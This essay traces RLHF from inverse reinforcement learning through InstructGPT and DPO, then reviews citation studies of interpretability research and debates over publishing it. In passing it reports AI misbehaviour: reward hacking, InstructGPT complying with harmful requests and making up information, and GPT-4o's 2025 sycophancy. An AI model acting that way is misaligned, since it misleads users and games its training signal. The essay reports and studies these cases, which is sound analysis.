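*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The first of four steps was to train GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts.

1. Contractors compared several of the model's answers to the same prompt and ranked them.
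2. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to predict which answer people would prefer. This took 33,000 prompts.
3. The main model practised on another 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

Comparisons have to become scores before a model can train on them. Most researchers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two answers, then:

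P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The reward model is only an approximation of what people want, so a model that trains against it for too long may find answers that score well and read badly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective, which includes a penalty for this:

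maximise: average reward − β × (divergence from the original model)

The divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the original model's, and β sets the size of the penalty.

### Tracing the method through its references

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older idea, infers the reward someone is pursuing from their behaviour. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), proposed it for teaching machines skilled behaviour and for finding out what natural systems are optimising. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), addressed tasks such as driving, where it is hard to specify the trade-offs between aims. Neither abstract mentions any danger from AI.

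*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from OpenAI and DeepMind, brought human feedback to modern neural networks. People watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the clip they preferred. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair. The system learned most of the standard tasks from between 30 minutes and five hours of their time, without seeing the true score. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task with no obvious way to write a reward.

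Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for the work. The first, which is commercial or scientific, is that many useful tasks have no clear reward, and solving this problem would allow machine learning to be used for more of them. The second is that a system may optimise the reward it was given without doing what people want. They connect this with concerns about misalignment, and cite Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Two of the paper's six authors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*.

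This paper is less closely related to inverse reinforcement learning than the usual accounts of its origins suggest. Christiano and colleagues cite Ng and Russell for an alternative that needs demonstrations, which a person can't easily give for a robot with an unfamiliar body. They say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and they list ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings. They describe their own contribution as making the approach work at scale. The 2017 paper therefore gave a method from mainstream machine learning a safety motive and returned it to the field in a more powerful form. It also credits its closest precedents, which critics say some mechanistic interpretability papers failed to do.

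*Fine-tuning language models from human preferences*, by Ziegler and colleagues (2019), applied the method to text. Its abstract describes reward learning for language as key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks". Ouyang and colleagues followed its procedure closely in 2022. They were members of OpenAI's alignment team or worked with it, and they aimed to make models do what a given set of people want. They call RLHF a building block in several proposals for aligning AI systems more capable than people. In a footnote, they distinguish their work from the common practice of fine-tuning on human data to make a model perform well on a company's particular use case.

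Safety research was already difficult to distinguish from commercial development in 2022, when "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" introduced InstructGPT. The prompts in its experiment came mainly from OpenAI's customers. The paper recommended the method partly because training the largest InstructGPT model took only about 1.8% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Any company selling a language model would want that result, whatever its views on AI risk.

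Rafailov and colleagues had a mostly practical motive. They found RLHF complicated and often unstable, and showed how to get rid of the separate reward model. The best possible model under the objective above has a known mathematical form, so one can work backwards from the model to the reward it implies:

r(A) = β × log[π(A) / π_ref(A)] + a constant for the prompt

Here π(A) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer A, and π_ref(A) is the original model's. The preference formula uses only differences between scores, so the constant cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the formula and trains the main model on the comparisons directly. The paper's introduction mentions safety in a line about building systems that are "safe, performant, and controllable". The rest of the case for DPO is that it is simpler, needs less computation and is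 at least as good.

DPO made the research much more accessible. According to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, part of a course on RLHF, many groups were struggling to build open versions of RLHF when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023. It took them until about the autumn to find the right data and settings, and then a few successful models led to a great deal of work in 2024. By 2025 the excitement had moved to reinforcement learning methods. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) covers both RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the learned reward with an automatic check, for instance of a mathematical answer. A paper on that method may cite the 2017 work as a precursor even though the method uses no human feedback.

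### How widely people cite these papers

The website Paper Digest uses citations to rank the most influential papers from each year of a conference. Its March 2026 edition placed Christiano and colleagues 15th among papers from NeurIPS 2017, Ouyang and colleagues first for 2022 and Rafailov and colleagues second for 2023. These positions compare papers of the same age, which is fairer than comparing total citations. They don't show the size of the gap between one place and the next, and they don't cover the two inverse reinforcement learning papers.

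The available citation totals come from different databases and dates, so they are not comparable. Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024) showed 1,373 citations for Abbeel and Ng's paper in February 2024. A listing saved in April 2026 showed 4,260 for the paper by Ouyang and colleagues, the top paper of NeurIPS 2022. That is fewer than the roughly 5,000 that Google Scholar shows for *Concrete Problems*, probably because the listing misses a large share of the citations, as OpenAlex does for the paper that introduced the transformer.

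Other evidence of uptake is consistent with the ranking. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that the number of reinforcement learning papers at five conferences rose every year from 2017, when there were about 138, to 2025. Growth sped up in 2024 and 2025, which the study links to RLHF and to training models to reason, though it didn't separate their effects from those of other causes. The method has also reached fields well outside machine learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians, cites work on human feedback in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* and *Operations Research*.

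### What the older map showed

None of this was visible on the CSET citation map, where the three reward learning clusters Toner and Acharya found were mainly about robots.

| Main subject of the cluster | Papers |
|---|---|
| Robots that learn from people and work with them, mostly by copying demonstrations | 2,252 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback and demonstrations | 1,352 |
| Other ways for people to help train robots, such as teaching | 435 |

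Brenna Argall and colleagues' 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstration was the most cited work in the three clusters, followed by Abbeel and Ng's paper and then Ng and Russell's. Researchers published on reward learning at a steady rate in the early 2010s and considerably more in the second half of the decade, though output grew more slowly than in robustness and interpretability.

Toner and Acharya called reward learning "a more awkward fit" with AI safety than the other two areas. They knew of individual researchers who worked on it because they worried about giving AI systems the wrong goals, but much of the work seemed to have other aims, such as making robots respond better to individual users. Toner and Acharya also included papers on robots that copy demonstrations, though a robot can copy a demonstration without learning what the person wanted. Without these papers, the largest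 cluster would have lost most of its contents.

Their version of the map dated from before August 2021, when RLHF for language was a handful of recent papers. Ouyang and colleagues released their paper in March 2022, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. A citation map places a subject according to which papers have already cited one another, and the citations that would have moved human feedback from robotics to language models didn't exist yet.

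The map is still good evidence about the period it covers, before chatbots, when most researchers who taught machines from human behaviour were roboticists with little evident interest in AI risk. But it does not show that human feedback was marginal to AI safety, or that mainstream researchers began using it only after safety researchers had finished with it.

### What a citation to the 2017 paper means

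No published study seems to have sorted the papers that cite Christiano and colleagues by whether they discuss safety. The closest is *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), which examined the references in papers on reward models and on evaluation metrics, the automatic measures researchers use to grade machine-written text. It covered up to 300 papers a year on each subject from 2021 to 2025. Almost 40% of the references in reward model papers were to other work on reward models, and fewer than 10% of references crossed between the two subjects. Reward model papers mostly cited work from machine learning conferences and seldom cited work from language or vision conferences.

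The 40% figure is rough because Gehrmann didn't adjust for the size of the fields and counted any cited paper with "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy" in its title or abstract, including many on reinforcement learning unrelated to human feedback. Even so, the conference results indicate that research on a method safety researchers helped to establish now draws mainly on mainstream machine learning and has weak links with language research. NLP specialists describe a similar gap between their field and mechanistic interpretability.

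Gehrmann also tested whether the gap does harm. One benchmark for reward models asks which of two translations people rated higher, but its original evaluation included no existing translation metrics. On the harder pairs from English into Chinese, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters was right 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o. On translations into English, the metric scored 59%, while GPT-4o scored 71% from German and 77% from Chinese. The results are mixed, but the missing baseline is the kind of omission that would make neglect of a neighbouring field harmful.

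The InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues, cites some earlier research on generating text with reinforcement learning, including a paper by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues that Gehrmann counts as part of this research. One of Gehrmann's historical criticisms, that the InstructGPT paper has no such references, therefore goes too far.

Seven papers that cite the 2017 work illustrate how differently people use it. Some are famous and others turned up in searches about AI safety, so they are not a random sample, and the split below can't be generalized to all papers that cite the work. They are sorted by their abstracts where possible, and otherwise by passages about their aims or the method.

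- **Safety or alignment is a main concern (three papers).** Ouyang and colleagues wanted to align language models with their users. *SEAL* (2024), which examines the data used for alignment, describes RLHF as a key approach to AI safety. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) cites the 2017 paper in order to argue that the method is badly insufficient for safety.
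- **The method is the main concern (three papers).** *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, takes over the 2017 paper's framework and formula. Rafailov and colleagues offer a simpler alternative to RLHF. Gehrmann cites it as the origin of RLHF in an argument about evaluation.
- **Unclear (one paper).** *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) hopes to help AI systems perform better for people, which could describe either aim.

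A larger count by abstract would have the same problem as this small one, because an abstract can leave out a paper's safety motive. The abstract of the 2017 paper doesn't mention misalignment. It presents the work as a way to communicate complex goals and reduce the human oversight needed. Only the introduction raises the worry about AI systems with the wrong objectives. A program that reads titles and abstracts, like the one Silva used, could miss that motive in the paper whose influence is being studied.

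The opposite error, counting a mainstream paper as safety research, is at least as likely. "Align" has become an ordinary word for making a chatbot follow instructions, and Rafailov and colleagues use it in their abstract for matching human preferences. Someone sorting papers by topic would therefore probably class theirs as safety research, though someone sorting by motive would not.

### Influence on the mainstream, or loss of purpose

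The case for influence starts with the people involved. Christiano has written that before 2017 most machine learning researchers, and many in alignment, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. A small group with safety concerns showed it was practical, and the mainstream followed. Users also got some of the benefits the group intended. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers on tasks that required using only the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3.

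Some of the field's ideas spread along with the method. In a paper about evaluation, Gehrmann, who works at the financial data company Bloomberg, cites *Concrete Problems* for reward hacking and treats reward hacking as a central difficulty in training language models. There the term mostly refers to producing text that scores well but reads poorly, a much milder problem than the disasters that worried some of the people who popularised it.

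Others doubt that mainstream machine learning needed safety research to develop RLHF. Between 2016 and 2018, language researchers were already using reinforcement learning to train translation and summarisation models, with automatic metrics as the reward. Those metrics compared words with a reference text, and models learned to exploit them, so researchers began to use learned measures of meaning instead. Gehrmann regards this as a clear path towards using better metrics as reward models. This history suggests that something close to RLHF would have emerged without the 2017 paper, though perhaps later and without direct human comparisons.

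The argument that the method lost its purpose rests on what later researchers optimised. InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm, and it was more toxic than a GPT-3 model of the same size when told to be as biased as possible. DPO made preference training easier without addressing either problem. Christiano doesn't think improvements to RLHF automatically count as progress on alignment, and argues that researchers should show which important failure their work addresses. By that standard, many papers in the literature that began with the 2017 paper may not be alignment research.

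The method never had only one purpose, so "lost" is a little too strong. Christiano and colleagues put wider use of reinforcement learning ahead of misalignment in their introduction, and Ouyang and colleagues judged their models mainly by how contractors rated the answers to customers' prompts. Later researchers who cared only about usefulness were pursuing one of the method's original aims.

A sharper dispute is whether RLHF made the world less safe by making AI products better. In the Alignment Forum discussion *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic of Christiano's position argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, mostly thanks to RLHF. Christiano replied that a chat interface, easy access and the public's unfamiliarity with recent progress mattered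 more, and that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Christiano also said that John Schulman's team had probably built ChatGPT and would have turned to RLHF or something equally good anyway. Christiano's "wild" guess was that all of Christiano's own work in this area had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

The InstructGPT results count somewhat against the claim that imitation works nearly as well. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to a baseline trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time. That is a substantial improvement in quality, but it doesn't show how many people would have signed up for a slightly worse chatbot. The estimates of $10 billion and a few days are both guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and citations can't show which is more accurate.

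Christiano's main defence is that RLHF was meant as a first step towards methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge unaided, such as debate, where models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. He concedes that most of the follow-up work did not succeed with GPT-3. This defence is easier to check against the literature. If researchers had adopted the purpose along with the method, a fair number of the papers citing the 2017 work should also cite research on debate or similar proposals, and that share should have held up after 2022. Anyone with the reference lists could calculate it, but there seems to be no published figure.

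## Who cites interpretability research

Interpretability seems to be the only subject close to AI safety with a detailed published study of who cites it. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested a common complaint in NLP that research on how language models work has little effect on how people build them. They found that most citations to this research come from outside interpretability. But they studied interpretability across NLP as a whole, and most of that work probably doesn't come from people worried about AI risk.

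### How the study worked

Mosbach and colleagues started with 9,248 papers from the 2018 to 2023 meetings of ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences. They used Semantic Scholar to collect everything those papers cited and everything that cited them, which gave a graph of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations.

Both conferences sort papers into tracks by subject, and since 2020 they have had an "interpretability and analysis" track. It contributed 477 papers, about 7% of those with a listed track. The study uses this label for any paper that aims to better understand how NLP systems behave or work internally. That includes research on circuits and probes, but also studies of a model's limits or biases that don't examine its internals.

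Papers from other venues have no track, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict one from the title and abstract. It scored 0.61 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both wrongly included and wrongly omitted papers. They considered this reasonable because many papers could fit several tracks. The classifier correctly classified papers as interpretability or not for 78.1% of 105 papers that survey respondents had named, and 87.8% of 556 papers that two of the researchers had labelled by hand.

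In the sample behind the second figure, the classifier was right about every paper it labelled as interpretability, but it recognised only 42% of the interpretability papers. Together, these figures imply that about 118 of the 556 papers were about interpretability and that the classifier put 68 of them in other tracks. Mosbach and colleagues say that missing so many makes their positive results conservative. But it probably inflates their main result, because when the classifier misses an interpretability paper, that paper's references to other interpretability work count as citations from outside. The classifier should do better on interpretability papers in general, as it did on the 105 that respondents named, because this sample presumably consisted mostly of papers it had already placed in other tracks.

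### Citations from other tracks

The ACL and EMNLP papers alone give a more reliable figure, because the conferences themselves assigned the papers to tracks. In that set, interpretability papers received 2,283 citations, of which 846 came from other interpretability papers, so the incoming rate is 63%.

Papers outside the interpretability track supply 63% of the citations to it, which is less impressive given that they make up 93% of the set. Interpretability papers are the other 7% but supply 37% of the citations, over five times their proportional share. This seems normal for an NLP topic. When Mosbach and colleagues compared tracks by the share of citations that came from within each track, interpretability was near the middle.

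The citing tracks varied widely around this average. Papers on large language models gave 11.2% of their references within the set to interpretability, more than its size would predict, while papers on sentiment analysis gave 1.3%. Dates may explain part of the gap, since most papers on large language models are recent and were written when there was more interpretability research to cite. Across the whole graph, papers on machine learning and on efficient methods also cited interpretability more often than most. These tracks are close to model building, so their citations are evidence against the complaint that the study set out to test.

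A typical interpretability paper also does fairly well on total citations. By the Citation Success Index, a random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Only papers on ethics or large language models had an advantage over interpretability papers that year.

Interpretability had the second-highest median betweenness centrality of any track, behind large language models. Mosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that interpretability is important to NLP as a whole. Centrality was only moderately correlated with citation counts (0.33), so it adds some information beyond them. It is less clear whether centrality shows influence. A paper that analyses a popular model may connect many parts of the graph only because people in all those parts use the model.

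### What the citing papers took from it

To understand the numbers, Mosbach and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of influential papers and sorted them by theme. The abstract of the published version gives the total as 556 papers: the 50 most cited interpretability papers, the 50 most cited papers on other subjects, and 456 papers from outside interpretability that Semantic Scholar automatically labelled as drawing heavily on one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. The main text's figure of 585 includes another 29 papers that more than one survey respondent had named as an influence.

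Researchers cited the leading interpretability papers most often as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results, so a large part of interpretability's outside citations show awareness of the work more than use of it. They cited the leading papers on other subjects mostly for methods, which is unsurprising because many of those papers introduced datasets or models, and anyone who uses a dataset has to cite it.

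Over 33% of the 456 outside papers proposed new methods, and Mosbach and colleagues offer them as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability doesn't lead to better models. The convincing ones include several new techniques for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. These techniques drew on an analysis of what the examples contribute. Others are weaker, such as methods for reducing bias that cite datasets of stereotypes. These datasets test how a model behaves without explaining why, and count as interpretability here only because the definition is so broad.

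The 33% is also uncertain. If the 68 interpretability papers that the classifier missed were all counted among the 456, the true share for outside papers could be between about 21% and 39%. It is also not unusual for NLP papers to propose methods, since 32% of the 50 most cited outside papers did.

Of those 50 papers, 22 drew heavily on at least one interpretability paper, by the same automatic label. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them. It's hard to tell whether 22 is low without the same count for machine translation or question answering, because a paper that introduces a new model or dataset might draw little on any single track.

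### What NLP researchers said

References don't record every kind of influence, so the study included a survey, which ran from March to June 2024 and drew 138 responses. Of the respondents, 61% did not work on interpretability. Within that group, 60% said interpretability gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed their picture of what models can and can't do. Only nine of all respondents said it had no influence on their work. Most respondents thought that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible.

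People who worked on interpretability rated its contribution to progress lower than others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these people may know the field better, or that outsiders may judge it by its few most famous papers.

The respondents were volunteers, and 133 of them called interpretability important, so the survey probably attracted people who already liked the subject. It also mostly reached early-career researchers. PhD students made up 41% of respondents, and only five respondents were full professors. Even in this group, 31% said interpretability was not important for engineering large language models, the area where an effect on leading AI systems would be most likely to appear. That was the highest figure for any of the five areas in the survey.

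### Research outside the starting set

The 477 papers all come from ACL and EMNLP. If a NeurIPS paper cites one of them, the graph includes the citation, but the graph doesn't measure citations to interpretability papers published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in the same way. The starting set also excludes posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, articles on Anthropic's website, and even papers from the BlackboxNLP workshop. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge all these gaps and say they may have missed influential work.

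The gaps matter for AI safety because the mechanistic interpretability community published mainly on blogs and forums until mid-2023. Mechanistic work is a theme in five of the 29 papers that survey respondents named, but it isn't among the leading themes of the 50 most cited interpretability papers. The study therefore mostly describes older NLP research, and its incoming rate of 63% can't be used as the rate for safety-motivated interpretability, which could be higher or lower. To learn whether outsiders use safety-motivated work, one has to follow individual findings.

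### From induction heads to a new architecture

The best-known example starts with Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text, they predict B when A appears again. The paper proposed that they might account for most in-context learning, with strong causal evidence for small, simplified models but only correlations for larger ones. It also presented reverse engineering models as a possible way to address safety problems.

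In December of that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this research to design a cheaper kind of language model. Transformers rely on attention, which compares every token (a word or part of a word) with every other. The cost grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model instead reads the tokens in order and keeps a running summary:

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i

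y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the current input, x_i is the summary and y_i is the output. Training sets the matrices A to D, which are the same for every token. The compute such a model needs grows only a little faster than the length of the text, but in 2022 these models were still clearly worse than transformers at language.

Fu and colleagues looked for the reason with two artificial tasks that the induction heads research had linked to in-context learning. In the induction head task, a special symbol appears in a string of letters and again at the end, and the model must give the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2". They compared two existing state space models with attention and with H3, the layer they then designed.

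| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |

The first two columns are for two-layer models and the last is for twelve-layer models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

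From the failures, Fu and colleagues inferred that existing state space models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens across a sequence. They built H3 to supply both. In simplified form:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, and ⊙ multiplies them element by element. The "shift" model stores the last few tokens, and the "diag" model can hold information for the whole sequence. Suppose the text contains the pair "a 3". When H3 processes the 3, the shift model still holds the "a" before it, so the inner multiplication passes the 3 into long-term memory. When "a" comes up again, the outer multiplication outputs the 3 as the answer.

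H3 closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap in perplexity between Gated State Spaces and the transformer. Interpretability research deserves part of the credit because it supplied a test that exposed the weakness. But H3's layer was loosely based on linear attention, an existing shortcut for computing attention, and the associative recall task also had an earlier source. The tests were an imperfect guide to performance on real text, where Gated State Spaces did better than S4D despite doing worse on both tasks. A version of H3 with two ordinary attention layers beat the transformer with a perplexity of 19.6, but Gated State Spaces with the same two layers added scored 19.8.

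Two later designs used the same research. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) says that "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks" helped to inform its design. *Mamba* (2023), which Tri Dao of the H3 team co-wrote, includes the induction head task among its experiments. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, the model solved the task perfectly on sequences of up to about a million. Mamba's main innovation was an update rule that depends on the current token, which lets the model retain some information and discard the rest. According to the survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), H3 was the last and most successful attempt to get a similar effect with a fixed rule. H3's design was therefore out of date within about a year.

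How much interpretability research influenced Mamba is debatable. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) say in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that induction heads directly influenced its selective updates. The experiment in *Mamba* shows only that its designers tested it on the induction heads task. Induction heads seem likely to have influenced Mamba indirectly through H3, because the two papers share an author and address a similar problem.

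The induction heads paper didn't appear at ACL or EMNLP, so its citations from H3 and Mamba don't affect the incoming citation rate in the study by Mosbach and colleagues. A study limited to those two conferences would miss one of the clearest cases of safety research shaping mainstream machine learning.

### The argument over publishing

Many safety researchers had wanted a different kind of influence. Some had worried that understanding models would make it easier to build more powerful ones, and H3 was a real example. Even those who voiced concern doubted that H3 itself would speed up AI much, but they thought it set a worrying precedent.

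Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* partly because of this concern, and set out the arguments on both sides. Their case for publishing is that alignment is probably too hard for small groups working separately, and that public work lets newcomers join in, attracts outside researchers and exposes results to criticism. They also thought interpretability suited academic venues better than most safety research, because it is less speculative and overlaps with established fields.

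They saw three ways in which it could advance AI capabilities:

- A finding might directly make models better. They knew of no case where this had happened.
- A finding might give other researchers an idea. They pointed to two recent papers whose authors had confirmed that the induction heads work was a core motivation.
- Interpretability tools might speed up ordinary development by showing sooner whether a model had learned something.

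Hobbhahn and Chan did not find the short list of examples very reassuring. They thought that as interpretability gets better at helping with safety, it will probably also get better at improving capabilities. If so, it may have done little harm only because it wasn't yet good enough to have much effect. They also expected a few findings to have most of the impact, so a researcher who has safely published five minor results has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one, and nobody can take back a result once it is online.

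They recommended deciding case by case. Researchers could share the riskiest work privately with a few trusted people and release safer work on the forums, on arXiv or at conferences, which reach wider audiences. They thought that finding one more circuit carries very little risk, while a fundamental insight into how networks work could carry a lot.

This advice would affect any later measurement of isolation, because some of the field's apparent isolation could then be deliberate. Outsiders can't cite a private document, and databases miss most forum posts. Researchers who followed the advice would therefore seem more cut off from mainstream machine learning than others, and their most important findings would be the hardest to trace.

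Hobbhahn and Chan also printed replies from several researchers, who disagreed widely:

- Neel Nanda opposed secrecy. Nanda wanted a large field that included academics, and thought the indirect effects of publishing too hard to predict to be worth much worry. Nanda considered the choice of research project more important, since work that is harmful to publish is usually not worth doing.
- Stephen Casper pointed out that many methods that make networks easier to interpret also make them perform worse. Casper thought RLHF, which was already "changing the world", deserved the same scrutiny.
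- A contributor who signed as Lucius argued that interpretability had been harmless because it was still very poor. Understanding a model well enough to detect deception would probably also reveal how to build a much better one, so the field should prepare secure ways to share results.
- Nate Soares would ideally have had a large community that shared findings freely among its members, kept them from everyone else, and promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

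Some people who favoured openness argued that because far fewer researchers worked on interpretability than on capabilities, publishing would help interpretability more in relative terms. Hobbhahn and Chan concluded from the same imbalance that most readers of a widely public paper will care more about capabilities than alignment. Which effect is larger depends on whether outsiders who read the work start doing interpretability themselves or only take ideas from it. A citation study could help answer this by sorting the outside papers that cite mechanistic interpretability work into those two groups, but nobody seems to have done one.

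Another post, *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, recommends choosing safer topics, either within interpretability or outside it. Nanda makes a similar point, that the choice of project comes before the choice of where to publish. The field has become more public since 2023, with its own workshops at ICML and long reviews co-written by company researchers, though it is unknown how much work stayed private.

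### Whether the findings have improved models

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that some interpretability research has produced real improvements, but most has not. People who worry that it advances capabilities and people who complain that it is useless can't both be fully right about its effects so far.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that interpretability research already has a long list of successes, including H3 and a later state space model called BASED, better methods of steering language models, and a change to vision transformers that followed from studying their internal values. Potts also discusses Zeiler and Fergus, whose paper was the most cited in the interpretability clusters on CSET's older map. They used their method for visualising a network to find a better image classifier, so interpretability had helped to improve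 a leading model years before H3.

Potts also claims that all major innovations in AI come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and counts even informal analysis as interpretability. That definition is so broad that the field is almost certain to qualify as useful. The specific cases are better evidence, though Potts chose them to answer sceptics.

Potts is much less positive about interpretability's benefits for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or any other mechanistic finding. Potts saw no success story for interpretability in safety at that point, and advised the field to diversify away from it. The clearest benefits of interpretability research had been to model performance,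 which is odd because many people took it up for safety reasons.

Orgad and colleagues give one possible exception from soon afterwards. They report that Anthropic analysed a Claude model's internal activations during a safety audit, and count this among the cases where interpretability led to a specific action with evidence that it was useful. They also mention a robotics project that traced a robot's performance to individual training demonstrations, removed the harmful ones, and matched or beat the best existing results with 33% of the original data.

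But they say such successes are a small fraction of the literature. They blame this partly on incentives, since researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful. Many studies use small models and artificial tasks. Others compare interpretability methods only with one another, though on the AxBench benchmark, prompting or ordinary fine-tuning often steered a language model better. Most methods also need access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for many leading models. At a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable.

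Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva worked on both the 2024 citation study and this paper by Orgad and colleagues, which describes the study's results more cautiously than the original did. Orgad and colleagues say the impact was mostly conceptual and that most citations did not credit interpretability with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. The original abstract stressed that many new methods built on interpretability findings. The two descriptions could leave readers with quite different impressions, but they are compatible, because background citations can outnumber the rest while hundreds of papers still make practical use of the work.

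Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concentrate on practical use in a newer survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. They complain that earlier reviews mainly treated mechanistic interpretability as an observational science. Their survey covers over 200 papers on finding the parts of a language model responsible for some behaviour and changing them to improve alignment, capability or efficiency. Some of the techniques edit a model's weights, while others adjust its internal values as it runs or skip redundant computations.

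The survey appeared in an ACL publication, and most of its authors work at universities in Asia and Europe, so interest in mechanistic methods extends well beyond the safety organisations that promoted them. But Zhang and colleagues chose papers about practical use, so their collection can't show what share of interpretability research leads to it. It also doesn't show how many of the techniques reached a commercial model.

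## How forum posts and conference papers cite and are cited

Many safety researchers first publish their results on blogs and forums. Citation databases contain few of these posts and almost none of the links inside them. Someone who counts only citations between papers therefore misses part of what safety researchers read and part of the attention their work receives.

### Links, references and reviewers

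A conference paper ends with a list giving each source's author, title and year. Forum authors usually hyperlink a few words instead. A link is quick to add and can point to a single comment, but it often omits the author and title that a database would need to identify the source.

Conferences assign referees and take months to reach a decision, while LessWrong readers can comment publicly within minutes. *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023), a forum post, urged safety researchers to write for academics. In reply, one researcher who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong called the wait for peer review an "insane slowdown".

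Readers who comment on a forum post can do some of a referee's work. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) posted *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, which includes a map of the field. One reader worried that they had lost information by grouping articles by their positions on a two-dimensional map. They replied that they had used all 768 dimensions of their data, and conceded that their write-up hadn't made this clear. Another reader asked how they knew that an apparent fall in arXiv papers was an error, and got an explanation.

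But these readers chose what to comment on, and nobody was responsible for checking the whole analysis. Several suggested more papers for the dataset, but none asked how the work related to earlier citation maps, as a referee might well have.

### Pingbacks

LessWrong has a counterpart to citation counts, called pingbacks. When a post or comment links to another post, the software adds an entry beneath the linked post, so readers can see what refers to it.

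The post by Kirchner and colleagues has 19 pingbacks, from 13 posts and six comments. Four of the posts appear twice because they are on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site. That leaves 15 separate items, nine of them posts. The posts include a survey of how alignment researchers work, a newsletter and announcements of two chatbots that answer questions about AI safety. The chatbots may well have used the dataset, but a pingback, like a citation, doesn't show whether the dataset was used or only mentioned.

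Pingbacks cover only links within and between the forums, so they can't show how isolated safety research is. A post that links to a NeurIPS paper creates no pingback, and neither does a NeurIPS paper that cites a post. Pingbacks also don't enter citation databases, because forum posts normally have no publisher to register their references and no formal reference list for a program to extract.

Kirchner and colleagues asked people who used their dataset to cite a longer manuscript on arXiv. Formal citations therefore go to the manuscript, and pingbacks go to the forum post. Someone who looked up only one would underestimate the attention the project received.

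### When a post becomes citable

Anyone can write a reference to a forum post by hand once it is published, because it has a web address. In January 2023 a forum user complained that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had no button for generating citations, unlike the mathematics site MathOverflow. Another user thought a button would be easy to add but much less useful than a listing in Google Scholar, where people look for research and see how often it has been cited.

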